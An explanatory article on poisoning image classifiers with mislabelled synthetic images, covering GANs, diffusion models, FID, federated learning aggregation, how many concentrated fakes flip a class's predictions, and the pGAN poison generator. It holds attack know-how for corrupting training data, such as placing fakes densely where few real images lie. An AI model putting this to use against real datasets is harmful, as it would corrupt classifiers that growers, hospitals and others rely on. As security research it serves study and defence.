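# Data poisoning of image classifiers with mislabelled synthetic images

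## Classifiers, labels, image generators and the attacker

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. For example, a grower might use a program that sorts pictures of grapevine leaves into healthy and diseased to decide which rows to spray. An attacker could use an image generator to make a picture of a diseased leaf, label it "healthy", and add it to the pictures used to train the program. One such picture changes little, but enough of them can lead the trained program to classify diseased leaves as healthy. Psychogyios, Velivassaki and colleagues (2023) tested an attack of this kind in *GAN-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks and Their Mitigation in Federated Learning Systems*.

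### Learning from labelled images

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an image's pixels as input and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. Training uses images that are each paired with a label. For each pair, the training program computes a loss, a number that rises as the classifier's probability for that label falls, and then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After many passes through the data, the classifier gives high probabilities to the correct labels for the training images, and usually for new images that resemble them.

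Training does not check whether labels are correct. If a diseased leaf is labelled "healthy", training makes the classifier more likely to label similar-looking leaves "healthy".

An attacker can put false labels on real photographs, and many do. An image generator offers a further supply: pictures that are in nobody's collection, in whatever number the attacker wants. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generator behind most of the early work, the generative adversarial network or GAN. It consists of two neural networks in competition. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the real data. Training pursues opposite goals for the two:

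$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ stands for a real image. The discriminator improves by scoring real images high and generated ones low, and the generator improves by making images that score high. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. They proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Actual GANs fall short of this. A common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator turns many different random inputs into nearly the same picture. An attacker who wanted varied fakes would then get near-copies.

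A plain GAN trained on several classes does not let the user choose which class to generate. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, solved this by feeding the class label to both the generator and the discriminator, so that the user can request, for example, a leaf with black rot. An attacker without a conditional GAN can instead train a plain one on pictures of a single class.

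To train a diffusion model, a program mixes random noise into real images in known amounts, and a network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step until a picture is left. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this method could produce high-quality images. A class or a text description can also guide the model.

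### What FID measures

Papers on synthetic poison often report how realistic the fakes are, and the usual figure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, defined it. They ran every real training image through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and kept the output of a late layer, which describes each image by 2,048 numbers. From these they computed a mean $m_w$ and a covariance matrix $C_w$, which records how the numbers vary together. They did the same for 50,000 generated images, which gave $m$ and $C$. The FID is then

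$$\|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The left-hand term grows when the generated images differ from the real ones on average, and the right-hand term when they differ in spread. A lower figure means a closer match. FID rose steadily as Heusel and colleagues added more noise, blur or black rectangles to photographs of celebrities' faces. Their best GAN scored 24.8 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. Three years later, the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues scored 3.17.

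FID has well-known weaknesses, some of which matter a good deal for small poisoning experiments. It compares only means and covariances, so very different sets of images can score alike. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted 512 images of noise until their mean and covariance matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but they scored better (24.7) than 512 real photographs held back from the reference set (58.6).

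Sample size also affects FID. Chen compared real CIFAR images with other real CIFAR images and got an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. An FID from a few hundred fakes is therefore hard to compare with one from 50,000. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites a constructed case in which even estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

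The 2,048 numbers also come from a network trained on ImageNet. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites several studies in which FID was misleading on images unlike ImageNet's, including human faces. The same may well be true of leaf lesions and medical scans. FID can also get worse while individual pictures get better. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) examined a case where extra denoising steps in a diffusion model improved an automatic score of image quality but also raised FID. They traced two thirds of the FID increase to a single direction in the 2,048 numbers, which runs roughly from cluttered scenes to simple ones.

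So FID is best for comparing generators on the same data with the same number of images. It also does not depend on labels, so a set of fake diseased leaves has the same FID whether the attacker labels them "diseased" or "healthy".

### Federated learning

Most published attacks with mislabelled synthetic images take place in federated learning, a way to train a model on private data without collecting it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A server sends the current model to participants called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or farms. Each client trains the model on its own images and sends back only the changed parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates into a new model, and the next round begins. The images never reach the server, so nobody there can check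 them for wrong labels.

A single extreme value can distort a plain average. If five clients report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0 for the same parameter, the average is 2.64, far from what four of the five reported. Robust aggregation is the general name for rules that limit this distortion. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, here 1.1. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest, which here also gives 1.1.

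Krum (Blanchard and colleagues, 2017) treats each update as a whole. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the nearest other updates, then keeps only the update with the smallest sum. Its formal guarantee requires at least $2f + 3$ clients when $f$ of them are malicious (*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, 2026), so it covers at most three attackers among ten clients.

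These rules assume that malicious updates differ markedly from honest ones. That is doubtful for a client that trains normally on mostly correct images and some mislabelled fakes. The assumption is even weaker when honest clients hold very different data. *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains that honest values for a parameter then already vary so widely that a filter can hardly pick out the attacker's.

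### How poison gets in

An attacker's options depend on how the attacker gains access. Security researchers call a set of assumptions about an attacker's access and knowledge a threat model. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists public datasets, web scraping, outside data vendors and malicious participants in federated learning as entry points.

With scraped data, the attacker controls the image, but whether they also control the label depends on how the collector assigns it. If the collector takes labels from captions or file names, whoever uploads the picture also chooses its label. If people label the pictures afterwards, they will probably label a diseased leaf "diseased", and the false label never enters the dataset. A vendor who sells labelled images controls both. When labelling is outsourced, a dishonest labeller can choose any label but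 not the pictures, which are mostly real.

Synthetic augmentation gives attackers another way to mislabel training images. Developers who have too few pictures of a class sometimes generate more, and they usually label each one with the class they requested. An attacker who has tampered with the generator can make it return pictures of a different class, so the labels are wrong even though the attacker never changed them.

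A malicious client in federated learning has the most freedom. It can fill its own dataset with any images and labels, and under some threat models it can also edit its update directly. Researchers often assume a weaker attacker. Psychogyios and colleagues let theirs add generated images to a client's data but not change the existing images or interfere with the training program. In their review of federated learning, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) note that privacy rules and natural differences between clients make poison hard to detect. But they also cite Bhagoji and colleagues, who found that mislabelled data can have little effect because the server averages the resulting update with many honest ones. How much the averaging weakens the poison depends largely on how many clients the attacker controls.

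That number is one version of the poison rate, the share of the training material that the attacker controls. Researchers count it in different ways. For example, if all clients hold the same number of images, one client in ten is malicious, and half of its images are mislabelled fakes, the poison rate is 10% of clients but 5% of images.

### What the attacker wants

In an untargeted or availability attack, the attacker tries to lower accuracy across all classes. The vine-leaf attacker instead wants the classifier to label diseased leaves as healthy but still classify everything else correctly. Class recall, the share of a class's test images that the classifier gets right, measures the success of this narrower attack.

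In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the classifier to react to a hidden trigger, such as a small coloured patch, and the error appears only when someone puts the trigger on a test image. Mislabelled fakes of a whole class need no trigger, so any ordinary photograph of a diseased leaf can cause the error. Backdoors have a large literature of their own.

In papers on federated learning, a "targeted" attack is often one aimed at a whole class. In much other work, including *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), it is one aimed at a single test image.

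That paper also gave clean-label attacks their name. In a dirty-label attack the label is visibly wrong, as on the vine leaf, whereas in a clean-label attack a person inspecting the picture would agree with the label, and the harm comes from changes to the image that are hard to see. Shafahi and colleagues altered a picture of one class so that the network's internal description of it nearly matched that of a chosen test picture from another class. When they retrained only the last layer of a network that told dogs from fish, one such image was enough to make the network misclassify the chosen picture every time. When they trained all the layers of a different network, they needed about 50 poison images for success rates of up to 60%. They point out that an attacker who controls the labels can simply add the chosen picture itself with a wrong label.

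Synthetic images can be clean-label poison too. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) steered a diffusion model at each step towards images that a classifier recognised as the intended class. They also steered it, much more weakly, towards images that would train a classifier to mislabel one chosen test picture. They then used an existing poisoning method to make small changes to the pixels, and kept the images that scored best on the attack's objective. On CIFAR-10, 25 poison images out of 50,000 caused the intended error in 30% of trials, and 50 images did so in 70%. The strongest earlier method succeeded in 0% and 20%.

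Souri and colleagues checked the labels by showing volunteers 500 of the diffusion images and 500 real ones. The volunteers named the right class for 96.8% of the synthetic images and 93% of the real ones. This is good evidence that synthetic poison can pass a label check, though the test used the images before the final pixel changes. The attack is also demanding, since it needs a diffusion model trained on all or most of the victim's data. It targets single images (or, in its backdoor version, images with a trigger), so its success rates cannot be compared with the loss of recall on a whole class.

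### Victim class, false label and the arithmetic of harm

The victim class is the class whose test images end up misclassified. The false label is the label the attacker puts on the poison images. In the vineyard, the victim class is diseased leaves and the false label is "healthy".

In the original papers, "target class" can mean either one. Souri and colleagues use it for the label that the classifier wrongly gives, which corresponds to the false label. Shafahi and colleagues use it for the class of the misclassified picture, so when they make a classifier take an airplane for a frog, "airplane" is their target class. Psychogyios and colleagues call the victim class the "targeted label".

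Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this sort of damage because it averages the class recalls, weighted by each class's share of the test images. Suppose a test set has ten equally large classes and the classifier gets 95% of each right. An attack that cuts recall on one class to 35% and leaves the others unchanged lowers overall accuracy by a tenth of 60 points, from 95% to 89%. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy might put that down to an unlucky training run. The drop would be only 0.6 points with 100 equal classes, but 15 points with four, which would be hard to miss.

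Recall does not show which labels the misclassified images received. The attack success rate is the share of victim-class test images that receive the false label. In the ten-class example, it could be about 60% if nearly all the misclassified images received the false label, or far less if they were spread across the other classes.

The attack also lowers precision for the class whose label the attacker used, although that class's recall may not change. For example, if a classifier tested on 100 images per class mislabels 60 diseased leaves as healthy and makes no other errors, it labels 160 leaves healthy, and more than a third of them are diseased.

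## How wrongly labelled fakes change a classifier's decisions

A classifier that had unlimited training data and learned from it perfectly would give each label a probability equal to that label's share among the training images that look the same as the picture being classified. It would then predict the most common label. Statisticians call this the Bayes-optimal classifier. Real networks only approximate it, but it makes the effect of the fakes easy to work out.

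### When a prediction flips

Let real images of the victim class make up a share $\pi$ of the training set, and fakes a share $\varepsilon$. Write $p(x)$ for the density of the real images at a picture $x$, meaning how thickly they cluster around it, and $q(x)$ for the density of the fakes. Every fake carries the false label. If no images of other classes resemble $x$, the ideal classifier gives the false label a probability of

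$$\frac{\varepsilon\, q(x)}{\pi\, p(x) + \varepsilon\, q(x)}$$

The prediction flips where this exceeds one half, which is where

$$\varepsilon\, q(x) > \pi\, p(x)$$

In words, a test image gets the false label if fakes outnumber real images in its neighbourhood.

Suppose the victim class has 1,000 real images and the attacker adds 400 fakes. If the generator copies the class perfectly, every neighbourhood contains fakes and real images in that ratio, so the false label gets a probability of 400/1,400, or about 29%. The classifier's confidence falls, but no prediction changes and recall stays at 100%.

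If the same 400 fakes are concentrated in a region that holds 200 of the 1,000 real images, such as leaves with one kind of lesion, then 400 of the 600 images there (about 67%) carry the false label, and the classifier assigns that label to the whole region. The other 800 real images have no fakes near them and are still classified correctly, so recall falls to 80%.

Finally, suppose the fakes look unlike any real image. The classifier learns to give the false label to images like them, but no test image resembles them, so recall stays at 100%.

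The condition also limits the damage. Because fakes must outnumber real images wherever predictions flip, 400 fakes can flip the predictions for fewer than 400 of the 1,000 real images. In general, the loss of recall is less than $\varepsilon/\pi$.

The analysis so far ignores real images of the class whose label the attacker uses. Some healthy leaves look slightly diseased, so some real images that resemble the fakes correctly carry the same label. With 400 perfect copies per 1,000 real images, the poisoned classifier predicts the false label for any image to which a clean classifier would give that label a probability above 37.5%. *Property Inference From Poisoning* (2021) proves a similar result for two classes, in a study of attackers who want to learn a secret about the training data. If the poison consists of typical images from one group, all with the same label, the classifier's least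 certain predictions in that group flip first.

### Fidelity, coverage and inspection

The three examples show that realism has two parts: fidelity, which means that each fake resembles real images of the victim class, and coverage, which means that the fakes together span the class. Perfect copies have both, the crowded fakes have fidelity but cover only a fifth of the class, and the odd-looking fakes have neither.

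Fakes without fidelity don't change how the classifier labels test images. Coverage determines how much of the class the fakes can reach, but greater coverage also spreads a fixed number of them more thinly. If the attacker spreads 400 fakes evenly over part of the class, recall falls by the share they cover, up to just under 40%. Beyond that, they are too sparse to change any predictions. Fakes spread evenly over the whole class reduce recall only if they outnumber its real images. For example, 1,100 perfect copies would bring recall to zero. At the other extreme, a generator with mode collapse might make 400 near-copies of one leaf, which would change the predictions for only the few real images closest to it.

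Naeem and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed separate measures of fidelity and diversity, called "density" and "coverage". Both use a neighbourhood around each real image that extends to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Density depends on how many of these neighbourhoods the average fake falls into, and coverage is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one fake. FID combines fidelity and diversity into one score, so a poisoning study that reports only FID doesn't show whether its fakes resemble the crowded ones or the perfect copies.

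An older experiment supports the point about fidelity. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy fell when the extra images came from CIFAR-10 itself, and fell about half as much when they came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. Adding images of pure noise, in any quantity, did not lower accuracy. This shows that networks can fit strange images without changing their decisions on ordinary ones, although it is not quite a test of fakes that all carry the same false label, because the labels were random.

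Realism can also help fakes escape inspection. A reviewer who sees only the pictures may throw out blurry fakes and keep convincing ones. If the reviewer also sees the labels, convincing fakes may be easier to catch, because a clear picture of a diseased leaf makes the label "healthy" look wrong. Fakes may also have to pass automatic filters that look for outliers, and pGAN, a poison generator from 2019, has a setting that makes its fakes more realistic but less damaging. In federated learning, the server never sees the images, so their appearance matters only through its effect on the client's update.

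### Random errors and errors that agree

The flipping condition explains why an attacker would put the same false label on every fake. Suppose 60% of the images in one of ten classes have wrong labels. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, each wrong label gets less than 7% of the images, and the right label is still the most common at 40%. If all the errors use the same wrong label, that label becomes the most common at 60%.

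Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, as the training data grow without limit, certain neural networks reach the best possible accuracy despite random label errors, provided that the share of wrong labels stays below $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes. With ten classes, the limit is 90%. If the wrong labels in each class all name one other class, the limit drops to 50%, because the problem reduces to a choice between two labels. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Under random errors, accuracy fell only slowly until the noise neared the 90% limit.

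In 2017, Rolnick and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled MNIST digits for each correctly labelled one, and a small convolutional network still got 91% of test digits right. The right label was still the most common, because random labels are sometimes correct. On average, it made up 11 of every 101 labels, while each wrong label made up 10. With ten random labels per clean one on CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network still reached 85% accuracy. They then skewed the errors on MNIST towards particular classes. Accuracy stayed close to its level under random errors until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

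More recent results suggest that labelling errors do damage well before they form a majority if they all give a class the same wrong label. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, relabelled 40% of the images of every MNIST digit as the next digit. After a single pass through the data, their network gave about 19% of each digit's images the next digit's label, regardless of which images had been mislabelled, so it had begun to associate the false label with the digit's general appearance. When 30% of the images were relabelled this way, the figure was under 4%. When 40% of the labels were wrong at random, the network gave any particular wrong label to only about 0.6% of a digit's images.

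*CARE* (2026) compares random and concentrated label errors on harder images, using a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes. Without the paper's proposed method, accuracy was 70.8% with 40% random errors and 67.0% when the same share of errors moved images from each class to one similar class. Raising the random errors to 60% lowered accuracy to 65.3%, so concentrating the errors reduced accuracy more than half as much as adding another 20 percentage points of random ones.

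### Networks that memorise wrong labels

The ideal classifier labels an image by a kind of vote among similar images. A large network can instead memorize the label of each training image, including the wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes tracked this memorization over 200 passes through MNIST with random label errors. An ideal classifier would have tolerated all the error rates in the table.

| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Share of right labels |
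|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 80% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 60% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 40% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 20% |

Accuracy peaked early, after three to six passes through the training data. At that stage, the network trained with 40% wrong labels still gave the true label to about 96% of the mislabelled training images. Memorisation began after ten to twelve passes, and by the end of training the network gave 98% of those images their wrong label.

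The final accuracies are close to the share of correct labels. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, derived this pattern for an imagined training set that contains every possible test image exactly once, each with one randomly drawn label. A network that memorised this set would be right about as often as the labels were. Real training sets are much sparser, so this is only a rough guide.

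A network that memorised all 1,400 training images, including the 400 perfect copies, would give the false label to about 29% of the victim class's test images. Its recall would fall to about 71%, even though the fakes are a minority. A simpler classifier, which labels each image by its nearest training images, can fall between this and the ideal. It errs on 29% of the victim class if it copies the label of the single nearest image, about 14% if it takes a vote among the five nearest, and about 1% with the 25 nearest. Real networks fall somewhere in this range, depending on their size, the length of training and how much data they have. In one experiment with real photographs, flipping labels worked only when it covered most of the class, which is closer to the ideal.

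Memorisation also occurs in larger networks trained on photographs. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports that ResNet-18, a common image network, eventually fitted nearly all its CIFAR-10 training labels, right or wrong, while its accuracy on clean test images suffered.

Stopping training early may not prevent the damage from wrong labels. Networks usually learn the true pattern before they fit wrong labels, but this order can reverse. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks doing modular arithmetic fitted wrong labels sooner than right ones when every training step used the whole dataset. A three-layer network on MNIST behaved similarly. Most image classifiers train on small batches, where the usual order is better established. Even then, a developer needs some sign of when to stop, and damage to one class may barely affect overall accuracy.

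### Crowded fakes in real networks

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues in effect tested the crowded example, using real photographs instead of fakes. They sorted CIFAR-10 images into 100 clusters, picked a cluster, and added more images of the same kind under one wrong label. The table shows how far accuracy on the attacked cluster fell, averaged over the five clusters with the largest drops.

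| Mislabelled images per real one | False share of labels | Loss, small network | Loss, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 16 points | 29 points |
| 1 | 50% | 33 points | 62 points |
| 2 | 67% | 48 points | 63 points |

An ideal classifier would have kept all its accuracy in the top row and lost all of it in the bottom row. The real networks lost accuracy more gradually. VGG-16, a much larger network pretrained on ImageNet, lost 29 points when the mislabelled images were still a clear minority, which is roughly the loss expected from memorisation. These are the worst five of 100 clusters, so accuracy on a typical cluster would have fallen less. When there were as many mislabelled images as images in the cluster, accuracy on all other images fell by only 1.3 or 1.4 points.

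The loss depended a good deal on how Jagielski and colleagues grouped the images. With one mislabelled image per real one, the small network lost an average of 19 points on the worst five clusters when they grouped images by pixels, and 33 points when they grouped them by the output of the network's last layer. So the "neighbourhood" in the flipping condition is best understood as a region of the network's internal description of images. How close two fakes are in that description may not match how alike they look to a person.

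In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) attacked groups that a person would recognise. They used a collection of celebrity photographs and reversed the gender labels of people who shared features such as age and hair colour. With two wrong labels for each right one, the largest of three networks lost 22% more accuracy on the attacked groups than the smallest network. But the smallest groups lost only about 9 points on average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks did not treat those groups as separate kinds of image. A group that is too small or too vague for the network to distinguish is hard to flip, even when most of its labels are wrong, and a large enough group is hard to flip because there are too few poisoned images. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) found that flipped labels gradually became less effective as the attacked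 group grew, though it tested only simple linear classifiers.

### Rare classes, similar classes and small datasets

The flipping condition compares the number of fakes with the size of the victim class alone, so an attacker needs far fewer fakes to flip a rare class than a common one. If nine classes have 5,000 images each and a tenth has 500, flipping the rare class takes 501 perfect copies, or about 1% of the poisoned training set. Flipping a common class takes 5,001 copies, or about 10%.

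Rare classes also make wrong labels harder to filter out. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) includes tests on skin-lesion photographs, where some diagnoses are far more common than others. One method, Co-Teaching, trains two networks that each choose examples for the other, favouring those that are easy to fit. With 40% of labels wrong at random, its average recall across classes was 50.5%. When the errors were concentrated on particular pairs of classes, recall fell to 35.1%, worse than ordinary training. This is probably because wrong labels that agree with one another are also easy to fit.

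Similar classes should be easier to confuse, because images near the border between them need fewer fakes to flip, but there is little evidence for this. On MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues compared label errors that favoured easily confused digits with errors that favoured digits chosen at random. They found little difference, and if anything the random errors did slightly more harm. Even the most similar MNIST digits are fairly distinct, so the result may not apply to diseased and healthy leaves.

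For the ideal classifier, only the ratio of fakes to real images matters, but for real networks the number of clean images matters too. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean digits to reach 90% accuracy with ten randomly labelled digits per clean one, and about 10,000 with 50 per clean one. In a small dataset, each test image has few close neighbours, and a handful of fakes can outnumber them by chance. Many hospital and farm datasets are small in this sense, so the same poison rate could do more damage there than on a standard benchmark.

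### Averaging separately trained models

The flipping condition is harder to apply to federated learning, because it is based on numbers of images, and the server combines models. Suppose ten clients each hold 100 real images of the victim class, and one of them adds 400 perfect copies with the false label. On that client, the fakes outnumber the real images by four to one, so its own model would flip the whole class. Across all ten clients, there are only 400 fakes to 1,000 real images, so the condition is not met.

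The relevant ratio depends on how the clients train. If each client took one small training step between averages, and the server weighted clients by their number of images, the average would equal a single step on the pooled data, and the ratio would be 400 to 1,000. In practice, clients usually take many steps, and their models drift apart before the server averages them. By then, the malicious client's model may give the class the wrong label while the other nine do not. Averaging the ten models' parameters also differs from letting the models vote, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its parameters. The poisoning could therefore affect the averaged model more or less than the pooled ratio suggests.

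## pGAN: a generator trained against the classifier, 2019

An ordinary GAN learns only to imitate real images. pGAN adds a classifier to the training, so that the generator learns to make images that look plausible under their label but give the classifier a high loss. Its designers wanted a faster substitute for an older method that searches directly for the most damaging poison but is too slow for deep networks.

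### The most damaging poison

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, set out that calculation. The attacker chooses a set of poison images $D_p$. Training on the clean data $D_{tr}$ plus the poison then produces a classifier with parameters $w^*$. The attacker measures the loss of this classifier on clean validation images $D_{val}$, which played no part in the training, and looks for the poison that makes it as large as possible:

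$$\max_{D_p} \; L(D_{val}, w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w \; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p, w)$$

This is a bilevel (two-level) optimisation because the problem of choosing the poison contains the problem of training the classifier. As written, any kind of error counts towards the attacker's objective. An attacker who wants a particular error can relabel the validation images with the desired wrong answers and look for poison that minimises the loss on those labels. In the vineyard, the attacker would relabel the diseased leaves "healthy" and keep the other labels.

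Poison images take a lot of computing power to design, because the attacker has to train a whole classifier to test each set. Improving the images step by step is also hard, because a pixel in a poison image affects the validation loss only through the parameters that training eventually reaches. Researchers could calculate this dependence with a formula for simple classifiers such as support vector machines, but the formula takes too much computation for neural networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead ran the training in reverse, recovering the earlier parameters one step at a time so that they didn't have to store the whole sequence. This made it possible to attack neural networks directly. However, the method generates only one poison point at a time, which Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021) list as a drawback in their survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*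 because of the computing power it takes.

### A faster generator

A generator can spread this computation over many images, because once trained it needs very little to make each new one. In *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) tried this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. They started from a real image with a wrong label, such as a 5 labelled "6". The autoencoder altered the image, and the classifier trained on the result. They then used the change in the classifier's loss on normal images to guide the autoencoder's next adjustment. Their attacker knew the classifier's structure and exact parameters.

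They compared the autoencoder with a direct method that nudges each pixel separately and measures the effect. On CIFAR-10, the direct method took 3,448 seconds per poison image and the autoencoder took 14, which is 239 times faster. This was the largest speedup, in a test that measured the loss on 1,000 normal images at each step. With only ten normal images, the autoencoder was 21 times faster on CIFAR-10 and barely faster on MNIST.

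On CIFAR-10, both methods cut accuracy from 71% to about 21%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 97% to 17% with the autoencoder and to 9% with the direct method. These figures are weak evidence of what poison would do when mixed into a large training set, because Yang and colleagues updated a trained classifier on one poison image at a time, with no clean images alongside it. In one MNIST test, the starting image lowered accuracy to about 70% before they had optimised it.

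The poison was also easy to detect. In the MNIST test, every poison image had a higher loss under its label than any normal image, so a developer who watched the loss during training would notice it. The method had no constraint to keep the images close to real ones.

### Three networks

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, designed pGAN to produce poisoned examples quickly and to control how much they stand out. It has a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$, as in an ordinary GAN, and adds a classifier $C$ that substitutes for the one under attack.

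The attacker first picks the false label, written $Y_p$. The discriminator's part of the objective is that of a conditional GAN:

$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}[\log D(x \mid Y_p)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid Y_p)))]$$

The classifier's part is its training loss with a minus sign, on a mixture of fakes and real images:

$$W(C,G) = -\left(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[L_C(G(z \mid Y_p))] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}[L_C(x)]\right)$$

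Here $\lambda$ is the share of fakes in the mixture and $L_C$ is the classifier's loss. The real images in $W$ come from all classes, but those in $V$ come only from the class $Y_p$. The full game is

$$\min_G \max_{D,C} \; \alpha V(D,G) + (1-\alpha) W(C,G)$$

The discriminator raises $V$ by telling fake images from real ones, and the classifier raises $W$ by fitting its training data. The generator lowers both, so it learns to make images that the discriminator scores as real and that give the classifier a high loss. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two goals.

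Every fake carries the label $Y_p$. If the label is "5", the discriminator compares the fakes only with real 5s, even when 3 is the victim class. A realistic fake in pGAN is therefore one that resembles the class named on its label, whereas a realistic fake diseased leaf labelled "healthy" resembles the victim class.

pGAN's fakes become less harmful as they become more realistic. At $\alpha = 1$, pGAN is an ordinary conditional GAN that makes 5s and labels them "5", so its images are extra data with correct labels. At lower values, the classifier's loss pulls the fakes towards images that look less like 5s, and at $\alpha = 0$ nothing keeps them realistic.

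Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrated this with two overlapping clouds of points in place of images. At $\alpha = 1$, the poison points covered the cloud whose label they carried. At $\alpha = 0.2$, they lay at its edge, where the two clouds overlap, but few were outliers. At $\alpha = 0$, they lay far from the overlap. Distant points can still do harm here because the classifier separates the clouds with a straight line, which a few extreme points can tilt. A more flexible classifier could give those points their own region without moving the rest of the boundary.

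pGAN avoids the two-level calculation by a shortcut: the generator raises the classifier's loss on the fakes themselves, instead of its loss on clean validation images. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, criticise a closely related shortcut, in which the attacker and the classifier compete over a single training loss, because that loss may not reflect the effect on test data. The same criticism seems to apply to pGAN. An image can be hard to fit under its label and still have no influence on how the classifier treats ordinary photographs.

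### Tests on pairs of classes

Muñoz-González and colleagues mostly tested pGAN on pairs of similar classes. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing and shoes) and Spambase (a collection of emails). For each setting of $\alpha$ they trained five generators, and they tested each generator ten times on separate classifiers trained on 500 examples per class (somewhat fewer for the emails). Poison rates ranged from 0% to 40% of the training set.

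Before training, an outlier filter compared each example with a sample of trusted examples that had the same label, and discarded it if it was too far from its nearest neighbours in that sample. The threshold let through 95% of real examples.

| Dataset | Classes | False label | Most damaging $\alpha$ | Effect of the filter at $\alpha = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 and 5 | 5 | 0.1 | removed some fakes |
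| Fashion-MNIST | sneaker and ankle boot | ankle boot | 0.1 | removed many fakes |
| CIFAR-10 | automobile and truck | truck | 0 | did not work properly |

On MNIST, the test error was 2.5% without an attack and more than 9% when fakes made up 30% of the training set. On Fashion-MNIST, the error started higher, at 4.75%, but rose less. So a pair of classes that a classifier already confuses is not necessarily easier to poison.

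Intermediate values of $\alpha$ produced ambiguous fakes. At $\alpha = 0.3$, many of the false 5s combined features of both digits, and some differed from a real 5 only in the upper stroke. The false ankle boots looked like high-top sneakers or low-cut boots, though Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that some real photographs are just as hard to classify. A person checking labels might well accept such images, so they fall between dirty-label and clean-label poison.

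To keep the classes the same size, Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced real images with fakes that had the same label. At a poison rate of 30%, the MNIST classifier therefore trained on 500 real 3s, 300 fakes labelled "5" and only 200 real 5s. Some of the errors may come from the shortage of real 5s, and would have occurred even if the attacker had deleted 300 real 5s without adding any fakes.

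The direction of the errors suggests their cause. The classifier gives the false label too often if the fakes work as the flipping condition describes, but too rarely if there is a shortage of real examples with that label. If the "positive" class is the one named on the fakes, as is usual for spam, both patterns occurred. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the attack mainly increased false positives when $\alpha$ was above zero, so more 3s were classified as 5s. On Spambase and CIFAR-10, false positives fell and false negatives rose (from 11% to 25% on CIFAR-10), which looks more like the effect of a shortage. In the Spambase tests, a poison rate of 40% would have replaced all but one of the 281 real spam emails.

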